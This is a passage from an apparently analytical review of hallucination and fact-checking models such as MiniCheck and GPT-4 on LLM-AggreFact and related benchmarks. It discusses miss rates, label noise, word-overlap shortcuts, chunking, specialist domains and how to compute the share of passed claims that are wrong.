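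### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows balanced accuracy on the test set for GPT-4, MiniCheck-FT5 (the largest of the original MiniCheck models, with 770 million parameters), and GauntletScore, the commercial system from Hobbs and Hinson.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Unsupported | MiniCheck-FT5, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 | GauntletScore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | whole news summaries | 10% | 69.9 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
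| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 49% | 74.3 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of interviews | 24% | 73.6 | 71.4 | 74.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | summaries of council meetings | 19% | 77.3 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 69% | 72.2 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| REVEAL | steps in a model's reasoning | 77% | 86.2 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | 27% | 74.6 | 67.6 | 77.5 |
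| FactCheck-GPT | single facts from ChatGPT answers | 76% | 74.7 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 20% | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| LFQA | long answers to everyday questions | 41% | 85.2 | 83.1 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth (added later) | answers and summaries from given sources | – | – | – | 87.8 |
| **Average** | | | **74.7** | **75.3** | **79.5** |

In the 2024 results, the small model MiniCheck-FT5 came within a percentage point of GPT-4. AlignScore reached 70.4%, and the older checkers scored between 61.0% and 67.9%. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters came last, so size alone didn't help much. With a threshold tuned for each dataset, the older checkers improved to between 63% and 72%, compared with 75.1% for MiniCheck-FT5.

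Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the larger model from Bespoke Labs, ranked first when LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard opened. Godbole and Jia report an average of 77.4% for it, just ahead of GPT-4-turbo at 76.2%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson compared their own 79.5% with the leaderboard and concluded that it matches the best published checkers, so the current state of the art seems to be about 79.5%.

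That is slow progress for a period in which language models improved a lot. Some of the gain comes from adding RAGTruth, a relatively easy dataset. On the ten original datasets, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, only 3.4 points more than GPT-4 did in 2024. Hobbs and Hinson also compare GauntletScore with two readers, A and B, that each judge the same claims alone and average 77.8% and 77.3%. About half of GauntletScore's lead over each reader comes from AggreFact-CNN, which has only 57 unsupported claims, so I wouldn't put much weight on differences of a point or two.

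A stronger general-purpose model doesn't guarantee a higher score either. In the smaller test by do Rosario and Atef, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8%. The test had only 495 claims, so that figure could easily be off by several points, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement.

Scores differ much more between datasets than between good checkers. REVEAL is easy for almost every checker, probably because its claims average 11 words and its documents about 100. ExpertQA is hard for all of them, and the best score has hardly changed in over two years. Length can't be the main reason, because LFQA's claims and documents are only slightly shorter, yet the three checkers in the table score 24 to 29 points higher on it. ExpertQA's specialist subject matter and its labels may both contribute.

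Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *InFi-Check* (2026), which trains checkers to identify the type of error, reports an average macro F1 of 81.4 for MiniCheck on six of these datasets. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results. On ExpertQA the score is 72.9, compared with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The change of measure can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the sample or the labels presumably differ.

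### Misses are more common than false alarms

Most checkers have a higher miss rate than false alarm rate. Godbole and Jia measured both rates on the benchmark's validation set, whose claims differ from those in the test set. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, giving 14 datasets in total. The table shows their results in percent, sorted from highest to lowest miss rate for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

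| Dataset | MiniCheck-7B: misses | MiniCheck-7B: false alarms | GPT-4-turbo: misses | GPT-4-turbo: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 69.5 | 6.0 | 71.2 | 2.2 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 47.5 | 8.4 | 59.3 | 3.7 |
| RAGTruth, recent news | 42.2 | 5.5 | 33.7 | 5.1 |
| RAGTruth, CNN/DM news | 36.9 | 6.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 36.3 | 9.4 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| ClaimVerify | 36.0 | 9.9 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
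| ExpertQA | 33.2 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 31.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 25.3 | 28.4 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| RAGTruth, MARCO questions | 25.2 | 18.8 | 27.0 | 16.9 |
| LFQA | 21.4 | 8.2 | 27.2 | 6.9 |
| RAGTruth, Yelp data | 17.6 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 7.4 |
| REVEAL | 15.0 | 6.0 | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| WiCE | 13.7 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 14.8 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 9.3 | 35.3 | 14.5 | 25.6 |
| **Average** | **30.6** | **16.0** | **34.1** | **12.1** |

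Godbole and Jia report that on 9 of the 14 datasets, the share of unsupported claims caught is more than 10 points lower than the share of supported claims passed. Going by the rates in the table, this happens on 7 datasets for MiniCheck-7B and on 11 for GPT-4-turbo.

Larger checkers don't necessarily miss fewer errors. The 770-million-parameter and 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck models have the same average miss rate, 30.6%. The larger one has a higher average balanced accuracy (76.7% compared with 72.8%) because it raises fewer false alarms (16.0% compared with 23.8%). The 355-million-parameter version that started from AlignScore has the lowest average miss rate of all, 24.4%. Its false alarm rate is 29.0%, which leaves its average balanced accuracy at 73.3%, but a user who mainly wants to avoid missed errors might still prefer it.

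Miss rates tend to be highest where unsupported claims are rare. In the validation set, 13% of claims in AggreFact-CNN and 20% in TofuEval-MediaSum are unsupported, compared with 77% in REVEAL and 83% in FactCheck-GPT. A plausible reason is that a model summarising an article works directly from the text, so its errors are usually small distortions of the article's content. In FactCheck-GPT, the documents came from a search done after ChatGPT had answered, so many unsupported claims may be unrelated to the document they are checked against. If that is right, the upper half of the table is the better guide for a product that writes from given sources and makes few mistakes.

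AggreFact-CNN is unusual in lacking labels for single sentences, so the checker judges a whole summary, 3.2 sentences long on average, as one claim. This makes a single wrong detail easy to overlook. The validation set has only 59 unsupported summaries. MiniCheck-7B marked 41 of them as supported, and GPT-4-turbo marked 42.

### Checkers disagree about what to flag

MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo have almost the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA, 60.0% and 60.8%. But MiniCheck-7B catches more of the unsupported claims (67%, compared with 53% for GPT-4-turbo) and passes fewer of the supported ones (53%, compared with 68%).

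The two checkers also often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia took all the claims that at least one checker flagged and computed the share that both flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. It was lower on datasets where unsupported claims are the minority.

This measure makes agreement look lower than a plain count of matching verdicts would. Suppose two checkers each flag 20 of 100 claims and share 12 flags. They give the same verdict on 84 claims, but the overlap is only 12 of the 28 claims that at least one of them flagged, or 43%. The overlap matters more to someone who wants to know which sentences are wrong. A developer who studies a system's errors by reading the flagged sentences would read a substantially different list with each checker.

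### Errors of stronger models

Most claims in LLM-AggreFact come from systems that are now old. Summarisers such as BART and PEGASUS generated the news summaries, and GPT-3.5 and small open models generated most of the dialogue summaries. The most capable model in the collection is GPT-4. *MiniCheck* cites earlier evidence that summaries from better summarisers are harder to check, which is why the benchmark uses only the best systems' news summaries. The same reasoning suggests that benchmark scores may overstate how accurate checkers are on text from current models.

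Human-labelled tests on newer output give similar results. When annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labelled summaries by ten language models including GPT-4o, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 62%. The test was deliberately hard, using summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe accuracy on typical summaries. Tamber and colleagues, who describe the long-running HHEM leaderboard, cite limitations in current hallucination detection as the reason for a second way of measuring faithfulness.

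Two benchmarks from 2026 include entailment models, but they provide little evidence about checking text from strong models or checking against documents. *HalluScan* ran a standard entailment model on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The entailment model scored 0.584 overall and 0.41, worse than chance, on open-domain questions.

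About three quarters of the entailment scores in *HalluScan* fell between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not the answer was right, and the cause is unclear. *HalluScan* attributes this to a tendency of entailment models to rate fluent text as well supported. But its formula subtracts the entailment probability from 1, so a score near 1 should mean almost no support. Some of the questions also came from datasets that don't supply a source passage, which leaves an entailment model little to check the answer against.

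The benchmark from Li and colleagues uses entailment only to compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model, as SelfCheckGPT does. On RAGTruth, this method had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, depending on which of four open models wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so these scores partly measure agreement with that model.

### How much of the error is in the labels?

All these scores treat the human label as correct. If annotators often marked supported claims as unsupported, a checker that passed those claims would appear to miss errors when it was right. Godbole and Jia acknowledge this possible confounder and leave it to later work. They also point to evidence that annotators sometimes had information the checker didn't.

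Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, went looking for bad labels. They sampled claims from the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. A language model first removed claims that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." After removing claims that copied the document almost word for word and balancing the two labels, they had 1,749 items. They then searched for problems in three steps:

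1. Four large language models judged every item and explained their verdicts. In 40% of cases at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
2. Three more model judges read the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. An item stayed on the list only if all three approved, which left 344.
3. Five of the paper's authors inspected these by hand, with two people per item and about four minutes for each. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

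The models were wrong in 68 of the 344 cases. The original label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole sample), and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous cases depend on background knowledge, such as whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" can both mean Manchester United. Others depend on precision, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable rounding of 1000.3.

The researchers corrected the wrong labels and called the result ClearFacts. They put the ambiguous items, with their original labels, in a separate set called GrayFacts. Here are the macro F1 scores for five of the nine checkers they ranked:

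| Checker | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

Every checker improved, but MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 scored 88.7, the best result in the study. It led MiniCheck-7B by only 3.4 points on the items from LLM-AggreFact, but by much more on the Hover and CoverBench datasets, which require more complex reasoning.

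I think the fall in rank is weaker evidence about MiniCheck than it seems. The GrayFacts scores are strangely low, given that random guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, but the way items were selected is a simpler explanation. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one large language model had produced a good argument against its label. Similar models will naturally contradict most of those labels too, so removing the items raises their scores. MiniCheck-7B agreed with the original labels more often on these items, so removing them helped it less.

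The ranking excludes the four models that searched for wrong labels. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because o1 is closely related to one of the four, o3-mini, and the Llama models are also closely related to one of them. The procedure also can't find a wrong label that all four models agreed with. In any case, the scores are close, with less than two points between third and sixth place on ClearFacts.

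Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original datasets, because they had filtered the claims, balanced the labels and inspected only part of the sample. The true share could be higher, since their filter had already removed many ambiguous claims, and wrong labels may remain among the items nobody inspected. But it could also be lower, because balancing the sample gave more weight to the "unsupported" labels, which seem to be less reliable. Cleaning reduced their number from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported items rose slightly.

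This imbalance matters for miss rates. Suppose a share $a$ of the claims labelled unsupported are in fact supported. If a checker catches a share $k$ of the truly unsupported claims and has a false alarm rate $f$, then, assuming the wrong labels are no harder than the rest, its measured catch rate is

$$(1-a)\,k + a f.$$

If a checker catches 80% of real errors and has a 5% false alarm rate, but 30% of the test's "unsupported" labels are wrong, its measured catch rate is $0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.05$, or 57.5%. Its measured miss rate is then 42.5%, more than twice the true rate of 20%.

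AggreFact-CNN may be that noisy. In the sample from Seo and colleagues, the number of unsupported items from this dataset fell from 47 to 21, and at most 12 of the lost items were ambiguous, so at least 14 of the 47 labels (30%) were wrong. If the same share applies to the validation set, the formula lowers MiniCheck-7B's miss rate from the measured 69.5% to about 59%, or to about 39% if all 12 ambiguous items are also counted as wrongly labelled. These estimates are rough because the two samples differ, but even at 39% the checker would miss many errors.

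The cleaned scores support a similar conclusion for the whole collection. MiniCheck-7B was 26.6 points short of a perfect macro F1 before cleaning and 18.8 points short afterwards. For o1 without examples, the shortfall fell from 27.3 points to 14.6. Bad and ambiguous labels therefore account for roughly 30% to 50% of the apparent error in these two cases, and perhaps less if the search for such labels favoured the models' own verdicts.

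A perfect score would be hard for a person too. When three of *MiniCheck*'s authors labelled 80 training examples by hand, their individual labels matched the final consensus 85% of the time in one half of the examples and 88% in the other.

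## Which unsupported claims get through?

Checkers catch some kinds of unsupported claim far more often than others. Claims that have little to do with the document seem easy to catch, which would explain the low miss rates on FactCheck-GPT. Claims that closely resemble the source are much harder to catch, and so are claims that require some inference to check.

### Copied wording with one detail changed

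Most of the wording in the incorrect sentence about the library, "A private donor paid most of the bill", comes from the passage. Godbole and Jia measure this kind of similarity with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. This claim has seven such sequences. "A private", "private donor" and "donor paid" appear in the clause about the donor, "paid most" and "most of" appear in the clause about the city, and only "of the" and "the bill" are new. Its ROUGE-2 precision is therefore 5/7, or 71%. "Public money covered the larger share" is correct but scores 0%. A checker that used only overlap would accept the incorrect sentence and reject the correct one.

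Checkers seem to rely partly on word overlap between a claim and its source. Godbole and Jia grouped the benchmark's claims by task and split each group into five bins by overlap. For summaries and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also passed fewer of the supported claims with low overlap, so they are more likely to wrongly flag a faithful summary that rewords its source.

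The likely cause is that a document usually does support a sentence that reuses its words, so a model can get many training examples right without learning much beyond word overlap. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite earlier studies of entailment datasets whose biases let models score well without understanding the text. Presumably that is one reason to train checkers on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool existing models.

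It hasn't removed the problem. When Harary and colleagues sorted the misses of a small entailment model by cause, a third came from surface patterns in the wording or sentence structure. Large models overlook details too. Of the 68 cases in which Seo and colleagues found that large models were wrong and the human label was right, 32 involved a missed detail in the claim and 25 a misreading of the evidence. (Those 68 cases include false alarms as well as misses.)

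Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for shortcuts in a different way. They trained a small neural network to predict the human label from surface features such as word overlap, with no access to the meaning of the text. Its predictions on new items then determined how difficult each item was:

- An item is *easy* if the network was confident and right.
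- It is *hard* if the network was confident and wrong.
- It is *medium* if the network was unsure.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested six checkers, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. All six were best at separating supported from unsupported claims on easy items and worse on hard ones. SummaC's performance dropped sharply, while MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini held up fairly well on medium items but had trouble with hard ones.

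Some of this drop may come from bad labels. If an annotator wrongly marked a near-copy of the source as unsupported, the network would confidently predict "supported", so the item would count as hard, and a checker that correctly passed it would lose points. The hard group also includes both unsupported claims that look supported and supported claims that look unsupported, so the result can't be used to calculate a miss rate. It is still consistent with the pattern that Godbole and Jia found.

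Rao and Callison-Burch trained a compressed checker with 1 billion parameters and sorted its mistakes by cause. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common cause was relying too much on word overlap, which led to errors on 5.3% of all examples. For instance, the model accepted a claim that the football manager Roberto Martinez thought Seamus Coleman deserved a free kick before conceding a penalty, although annotators had marked the claim as unsupported. The paper acknowledges that a larger model might make different mistakes, so the 5.3% figure shouldn't be applied to MiniCheck-7B.

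### Facts to combine and numbers to work out

According to the library passage, the cost was £3.1 million and the city paid most of it. The donor therefore paid less than £1.55 million, so "The donor paid £1.6 million" is wrong. The passage doesn't include a figure for the donor, so a checker has to halve the total and compare it with the claim to catch the error.

Claims that need this sort of reasoning account for most of the gap between MiniCheck-7B and o1 in the study by Seo and colleagues. Here are the macro F1 scores on ClearFacts, their cleaned dataset:

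| Source of the items | What the claims require | MiniCheck-7B | o1 with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | mostly finding the relevant passage | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| SciFact | comparing a scientific claim with an abstract | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Hover | joining facts from several Wikipedia articles | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| CoverBench | reading financial tables, structured data and other complex formats | 59.3 | 75.1 |

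MiniCheck-7B is close to o1 on the first two sets, but 10 points behind on Hover and 16 behind on CoverBench. The worked examples in o1's prompt don't explain the gap on CoverBench, because o1 scored higher without them (81.9) than with them (78.5), while MiniCheck-7B scored 60.0. These scores come from a separate breakdown, whose figures differ slightly from the main results.

Macro F1 doesn't show how many of these errors are misses. *StepGap* (2026) describes 13 misses by a checker that combines an entailment model with a large language model and checks each step of a multi-step answer. In six of them, the evidence had the right entity at the wrong level of detail, such as a year where the question asked for a date of birth, or a district where it asked for a municipality. The entailment model found the entity in the evidence and passed the step, although the answer was wrong. In other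 cases, the model writing the answer had filled in part of the step from memory, and the step passed because the rest shared some words with the evidence. Thirteen cases are too few for reliable proportions, but both patterns look like the overlap problem again.

High benchmark scores are weak evidence about such claims because LLM-AggreFact contains few of them. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,400 examples from the benchmark and kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label. They found six patterns of reasoning in these explanations. The most common by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Checking a series of steps was rare, with the highest rate, in RAGTruth, only about 0.9%. In AggreFact-CNN, however, about half of the items required information from several places, presumably because each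 claim there is a whole summary.

The benchmark may require a bit more reasoning than these counts suggest, because dropping the roughly 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label probably removed many of the harder ones. Still, Rao and Callison-Burch report that a specialised 7-billion-parameter checker did little better than chance on mathematical claims.

In one well-known example, the document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and MiniCheck-7B rejects the claim that water boils at 100°C. This is a false alarm, because the two temperatures are the same. The checker failed to convert the units, but it didn't let an unsupported claim through.

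Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. A small model trained on quantities recognised 96.7% of correct restatements, but only 36.5% when the restatement used a different unit, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. The failures are also false alarms. The corresponding miss would be accepting a false claim because it contains a number from the document.

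Zhang's benchmark has 1,500 pairs of sentences from scientific text. In most of them the second sentence misstates the first, for instance by turning 12 nM into 12 mg/mL or a 92% conversion into 9.2%. A system has to label each pair as correct or as one of four kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.7 had a macro F1 of 0.973, GPT-5.5 had 0.951, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had 0.229. The comparison puts ordinary checkers at a disadvantage, because they only decide between supported and unsupported and can't name the kind of error. Their scores of zero on some error types therefore don't mean that they missed every error of those types.

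In the same table, VeriFastScore, another ready-made checker, had exactly the same scores as a dummy program that labels every pair as correct. It seems to have passed all, or nearly all, of the roughly 1,170 faulty sentences. This may be partly due to how the test used it, but a user who ran it the same way would get no protection.

### Additions that happen to be true

Large models have a different weakness. They tend to label a claim as supported if it matches facts they learned in training, even when the source doesn't support it.

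Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to list every unsupported detail in a set of summaries. When the models reasoned step by step, they found between 51% and 67% of the errors that human annotators had identified. The researchers then took a random sample of 150 missed errors from each model and sorted them into four categories. Their examples all concern a source text about a Japanese spacecraft:

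| Category | The source text | The summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition | The spacecraft landed on an asteroid. | It landed on Ryugu. | The name is right but isn't in the source. |
| False addition | The spacecraft landed on an asteroid. | It landed on Bennu. | The name is wrong and isn't in the source. |
| Altered detail | It later returned the samples to Earth. | It will return them. | The return has already happened. |
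| Wrong combination | The mission was groundbreaking. | The research is groundbreaking. | The source uses the word for the mission. |

True additions were the most common category for all four models. To find out why, the researchers first checked whether GPT-4o knew the added facts. They turned each one into a question and measured the probability GPT-4o assigned to the answer being true. For true additions, most of these probabilities were close to 1.

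The researchers then replaced the true details with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London, and the models caught 88.1% of the errors. The unchanged source contained neither detail, so a checker that only compared the text with its source should have treated both versions alike. Some of the improvement could be luck, because a model that misses an error once may catch it on a second try. But 88.1% is well above the models' overall detection rate, so the main reason for the misses was probably that the models recognised the original details as true.

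A miss of this kind does no harm to a reader who only wants to know where the spacecraft landed. It's more serious when the document is right and what the checker learned in training is out of date. Suppose a shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 and an AI system still answers "30 days". A checker that learned the old policy may pass the answer even when given the new one.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether GPT-4o-mini judges claims by the document it is given, even when the document is false. They used ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia with matching documents, some of which contain deliberate falsehoods. If a document said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, for example, a checker should score "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" higher than "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", because the document supports only the first claim. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim higher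 in 0.2% of cases with accurate documents and 3.1% of cases with altered ones.

The model still followed the document about 97% of the time. But the test only checked which of the two claims scored higher, and both could score above the threshold and pass. The gap between the two scores was also significantly smaller for altered documents. The miss rate at a fixed threshold could therefore be higher than 3.1%, though the experiment didn't measure it.

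*Task Matters* (2025), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and the text it reads, found similar behaviour in GPT-4o. The researchers qualitatively examined cases where GPT-4o as a judge disagreed with human annotators, and saw it lean towards its own knowledge. They suspect the problem may get worse with stronger models, because GPT-5.2 showed the largest drop on a task about its own knowledge when the text contradicted that knowledge. This evidence is quite indirect, since it shows that text and memory interfere with each other but not that GPT-5.2 passes more unsupported claims.

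Small checkers store fewer facts than large models, so they are probably less likely to accept claims that are true but unsupported by the source. MiniCheck's training should also help, since many of its examples are articles with one sentence removed that the claim needs for support.

### Evidence that is split, cut off or missing

Keeping the highest score over all chunks gives an unsupported claim more chances to pass in a longer document, but splitting the document can still produce fewer misses than reading it whole. Suppose a checker misses 30% of unsupported claims when it reads a four-chunk document whole. If each chunk wrongly produces a high score with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, splitting gives the same miss rate when $1-(1-q)^4 = 0.30$, or $q \approx 8.5\%$. If $q$ is lower, splitting reduces misses.

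Godbole and Jia tested this by running MiniCheck-7B twice, once on whole documents and once on chunks of about 500 words. On documents long enough to need splitting, chunking lowered the miss rate on 11 of 12 datasets and left it unchanged on the other. Here are the results in percent for five of them:

| Dataset | Misses, whole document | Misses, chunks | False alarms, whole document | False alarms, chunks |
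|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 75.6 | 62.2 | 7.7 | 17.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 47.5 | 39.8 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| RAGTruth, CNN/DM news | 38.6 | 30.3 | 6.6 | 14.0 |
| RAGTruth, MARCO questions | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| WiCE | 13.5 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 36.7 |

Chunking made the checker stricter. The share of claims it passed fell by about 6 percentage points on average, so it missed fewer unsupported claims but raised more false alarms. On WiCE, the false alarm rate more than doubled. Balanced accuracy was slightly lower on most datasets.

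Word overlap may explain why checkers are stricter when a document is split into chunks. A chunk has fewer words than the whole document, so it matches less of a claim that draws on several places. Godbole and Jia looked at claims that overlapped more with the full document than with any single chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. The opposite change always stayed below 5%. Many of the affected claims were supported by evidence spread across the document, so chunking made their verdicts wrong.

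Cutting off the end of a source document harms detection more than splitting the document does. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested small detectors that run on a laptop, including an entailment model with 184 million parameters. In the main test, the entailment model read only the first 800 characters of each source document. The documents behind the summaries had a median length of 3,458 characters, so this cut removed about three quarters of a typical one. The model's AUROC on summaries was 0.567, where 0.5 is chance.

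They then changed only the way the model received the document:

| What the entailment model reads | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| All or most of the document, in chunks of 800 characters | 0.683 |

The score drops at 3,200 characters because the text exceeds the length the model is configured for. Chunking worked best but needed about twenty times as many model runs.

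Missing evidence leads checkers to pass some claims they should flag. If the relevant paragraph is missing, a correct summary and one with an altered date both look unsupported and get about the same score. Developers have to set a threshold, and a threshold low enough to pass the correct summary also passes the wrong summary.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also found that most of the six metrics it tested benefited from more retrieved context, though the effect varied by subject area.

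The search step can also fail to find the right document. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), large language models judged claims 14 to 22 percentage points more accurately when they were given evidence that annotators had selected instead of documents from an automatic search. These systems judge whether a claim is true, refuted or undecided, so the gain isn't a miss rate. But it suggests that a benchmark that supplies the right document will overstate the accuracy of a checker that depends on search.

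### Fluent inventions in short answers

Faujdar and Kadvani also compared tasks, using 2,000 test items each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. The data comes from HaluEval, in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated texts. For the entailment model, the reported scores imply these error rates, with false alarms rounded because they assume an even split between faithful and hallucinated texts:

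| Task | AUROC, entailment alone | AUROC, entailment plus text similarity | Misses, entailment alone | False alarms, entailment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.795 | 0.873 | 37.5% | about 10% |
| Dialogue | 0.713 | 0.749 | 21.9% | about 50% |
| Summarisation | 0.567 | 0.574 | 28.8% | about 60% |

The entailment model missed the most errors on the task where it was most accurate, because Faujdar and Kadvani tuned its threshold separately for each task. For dialogue and summaries, the tuned threshold kept misses down but also flagged at least half of the faithful texts.

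In question answering, the model missed fluent, specific, made-up claims such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". Its misses in dialogue included plausible errors such as naming the wrong director for a film. The summaries it missed differed from faithful ones in a single altered fact, often one whose source text had been cut from the shortened document. The model also flagged correct answers as short as "two", probably because a single word gives an entailment model very little information.

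These rates may not carry over to errors that models make on their own, because ChatGPT was prompted to write plausible falsehoods. On question answering, those falsehoods tend to share more words with the source than the correct answers do, so Faujdar and Kadvani counted high overlap as a sign of hallucination. With that rule, a word-matching score reached an AUROC of 0.817 on question answering, slightly better than the entailment model. The same rule would probably do badly on real summaries, where faithful sentences often copy the source. The word-matching result supports the decision to leave HaluEval out of LLM-AggreFact.

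### Specialist subjects and other languages

A single wrong word can reverse medical advice. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o change one detail in each of 646 correct medical answers. Just over half of the changes replaced a medical term or other entity, and 30% changed a number or dose. Others inserted or removed a negation, such as changing "patients with head injuries" to "patients without head injuries".

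Negations were the hardest changes to catch. An entailment model had a macro F1 of only 56.6 even when it received the correct passage, while a strong language model reached 91 with the same evidence. MedFabric is hard by design, because its creators kept only those errors that a language model had preferred to the correct answer. Its scores therefore describe the most deceptive errors, not typical ones. (Negation can cause false alarms too. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck often gives a lower score to a sentence reworded with "not", even when the meaning stays the same.)

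Kwok and colleagues also gave the strong model a wrong passage, and its macro F1 fell to about 35. They conclude that the model trusted the passage and was misled. But a system that gives every answer the same verdict scores 33.3 on this test, so the model may have flagged nearly everything. A checker in the strict sense should flag both the correct answer and the altered one if the passage supports neither, which makes the low score less alarming for that use.

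*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) gives a more direct figure, reporting that a system for checking clinical summaries caught 69.49% of unsupported statements. The system missed 288 of about 944, or 30.5%, which is almost the same as MiniCheck-7B's average miss rate on general text. The paper describes the 288 errors as comparatively few among 3,786 statements, but that total includes supported statements.

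Specialist vocabulary can also lead checkers to reject supported claims. On scientific claims from SciFact, the most common fault of the 1-billion-parameter checker from Rao and Callison-Burch was excessive caution, at 41.4% of its errors. For example, it rejected a correct claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Another 32.8% of errors involved negation or time. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* describes a related problem with climate claims, which people phrase informally while the evidence comes from scientific abstracts. In its climate dataset with the widest vocabulary gap, claims and evidence shared 4.7% of their combined words on average, compared with 12.2% in another. A checker that relies on shared words would probably reject many supported claims there.

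There is less evidence on legal text. HHEM missed very few hallucinations in the *HalluDetect* study of legal chatbots, but it also raised so many false alarms that it would miss little in any field. Its low miss rate therefore doesn't show that legal errors are easy to detect.

Languages other than English are a larger gap. Ramprasad and Wallace mainly tested metrics designed for English and leave open how multilingual ones would respond. The English results could be a poor guide when an answer and its source are in different languages, because the two texts then share few words apart from names and numbers. A checker that relies on word overlap might flag correct sentences and still pass a wrong one that contains all the right names.

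## How likely is it that a passed claim is wrong?

The share of passed claims that are unsupported, called the false omission rate, depends on how many claims were unsupported to begin with as well as on the miss rate. A miss rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of passed claims are wrong.

### Working it out

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and a checker has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 15%:

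| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| **Unsupported** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

Of the 795 passed claims, 30 (3.8%) are unsupported. If the product shows only passed claims, checking cuts the unsupported share of what users see from 10% to 3.8%. It also withholds 135 supported claims, which make up about two thirds of all flagged claims.

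For the general formula, let $p$ be the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. A share $pm$ of all claims is unsupported and passes, and a share $(1-p)(1-f)$ is supported and passes, so

$$\text{false omission rate} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

If the same checker, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 claims from a worse system and 300 of them are unsupported, it passes 90 of those 300 and 595 of the 700 supported claims. That means 13.1% of the claims it passes are unsupported.

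Odds make it easier to see what the checker contributes:

$$\frac{\text{unsupported claims passed}}{\text{supported claims passed}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-f}.$$

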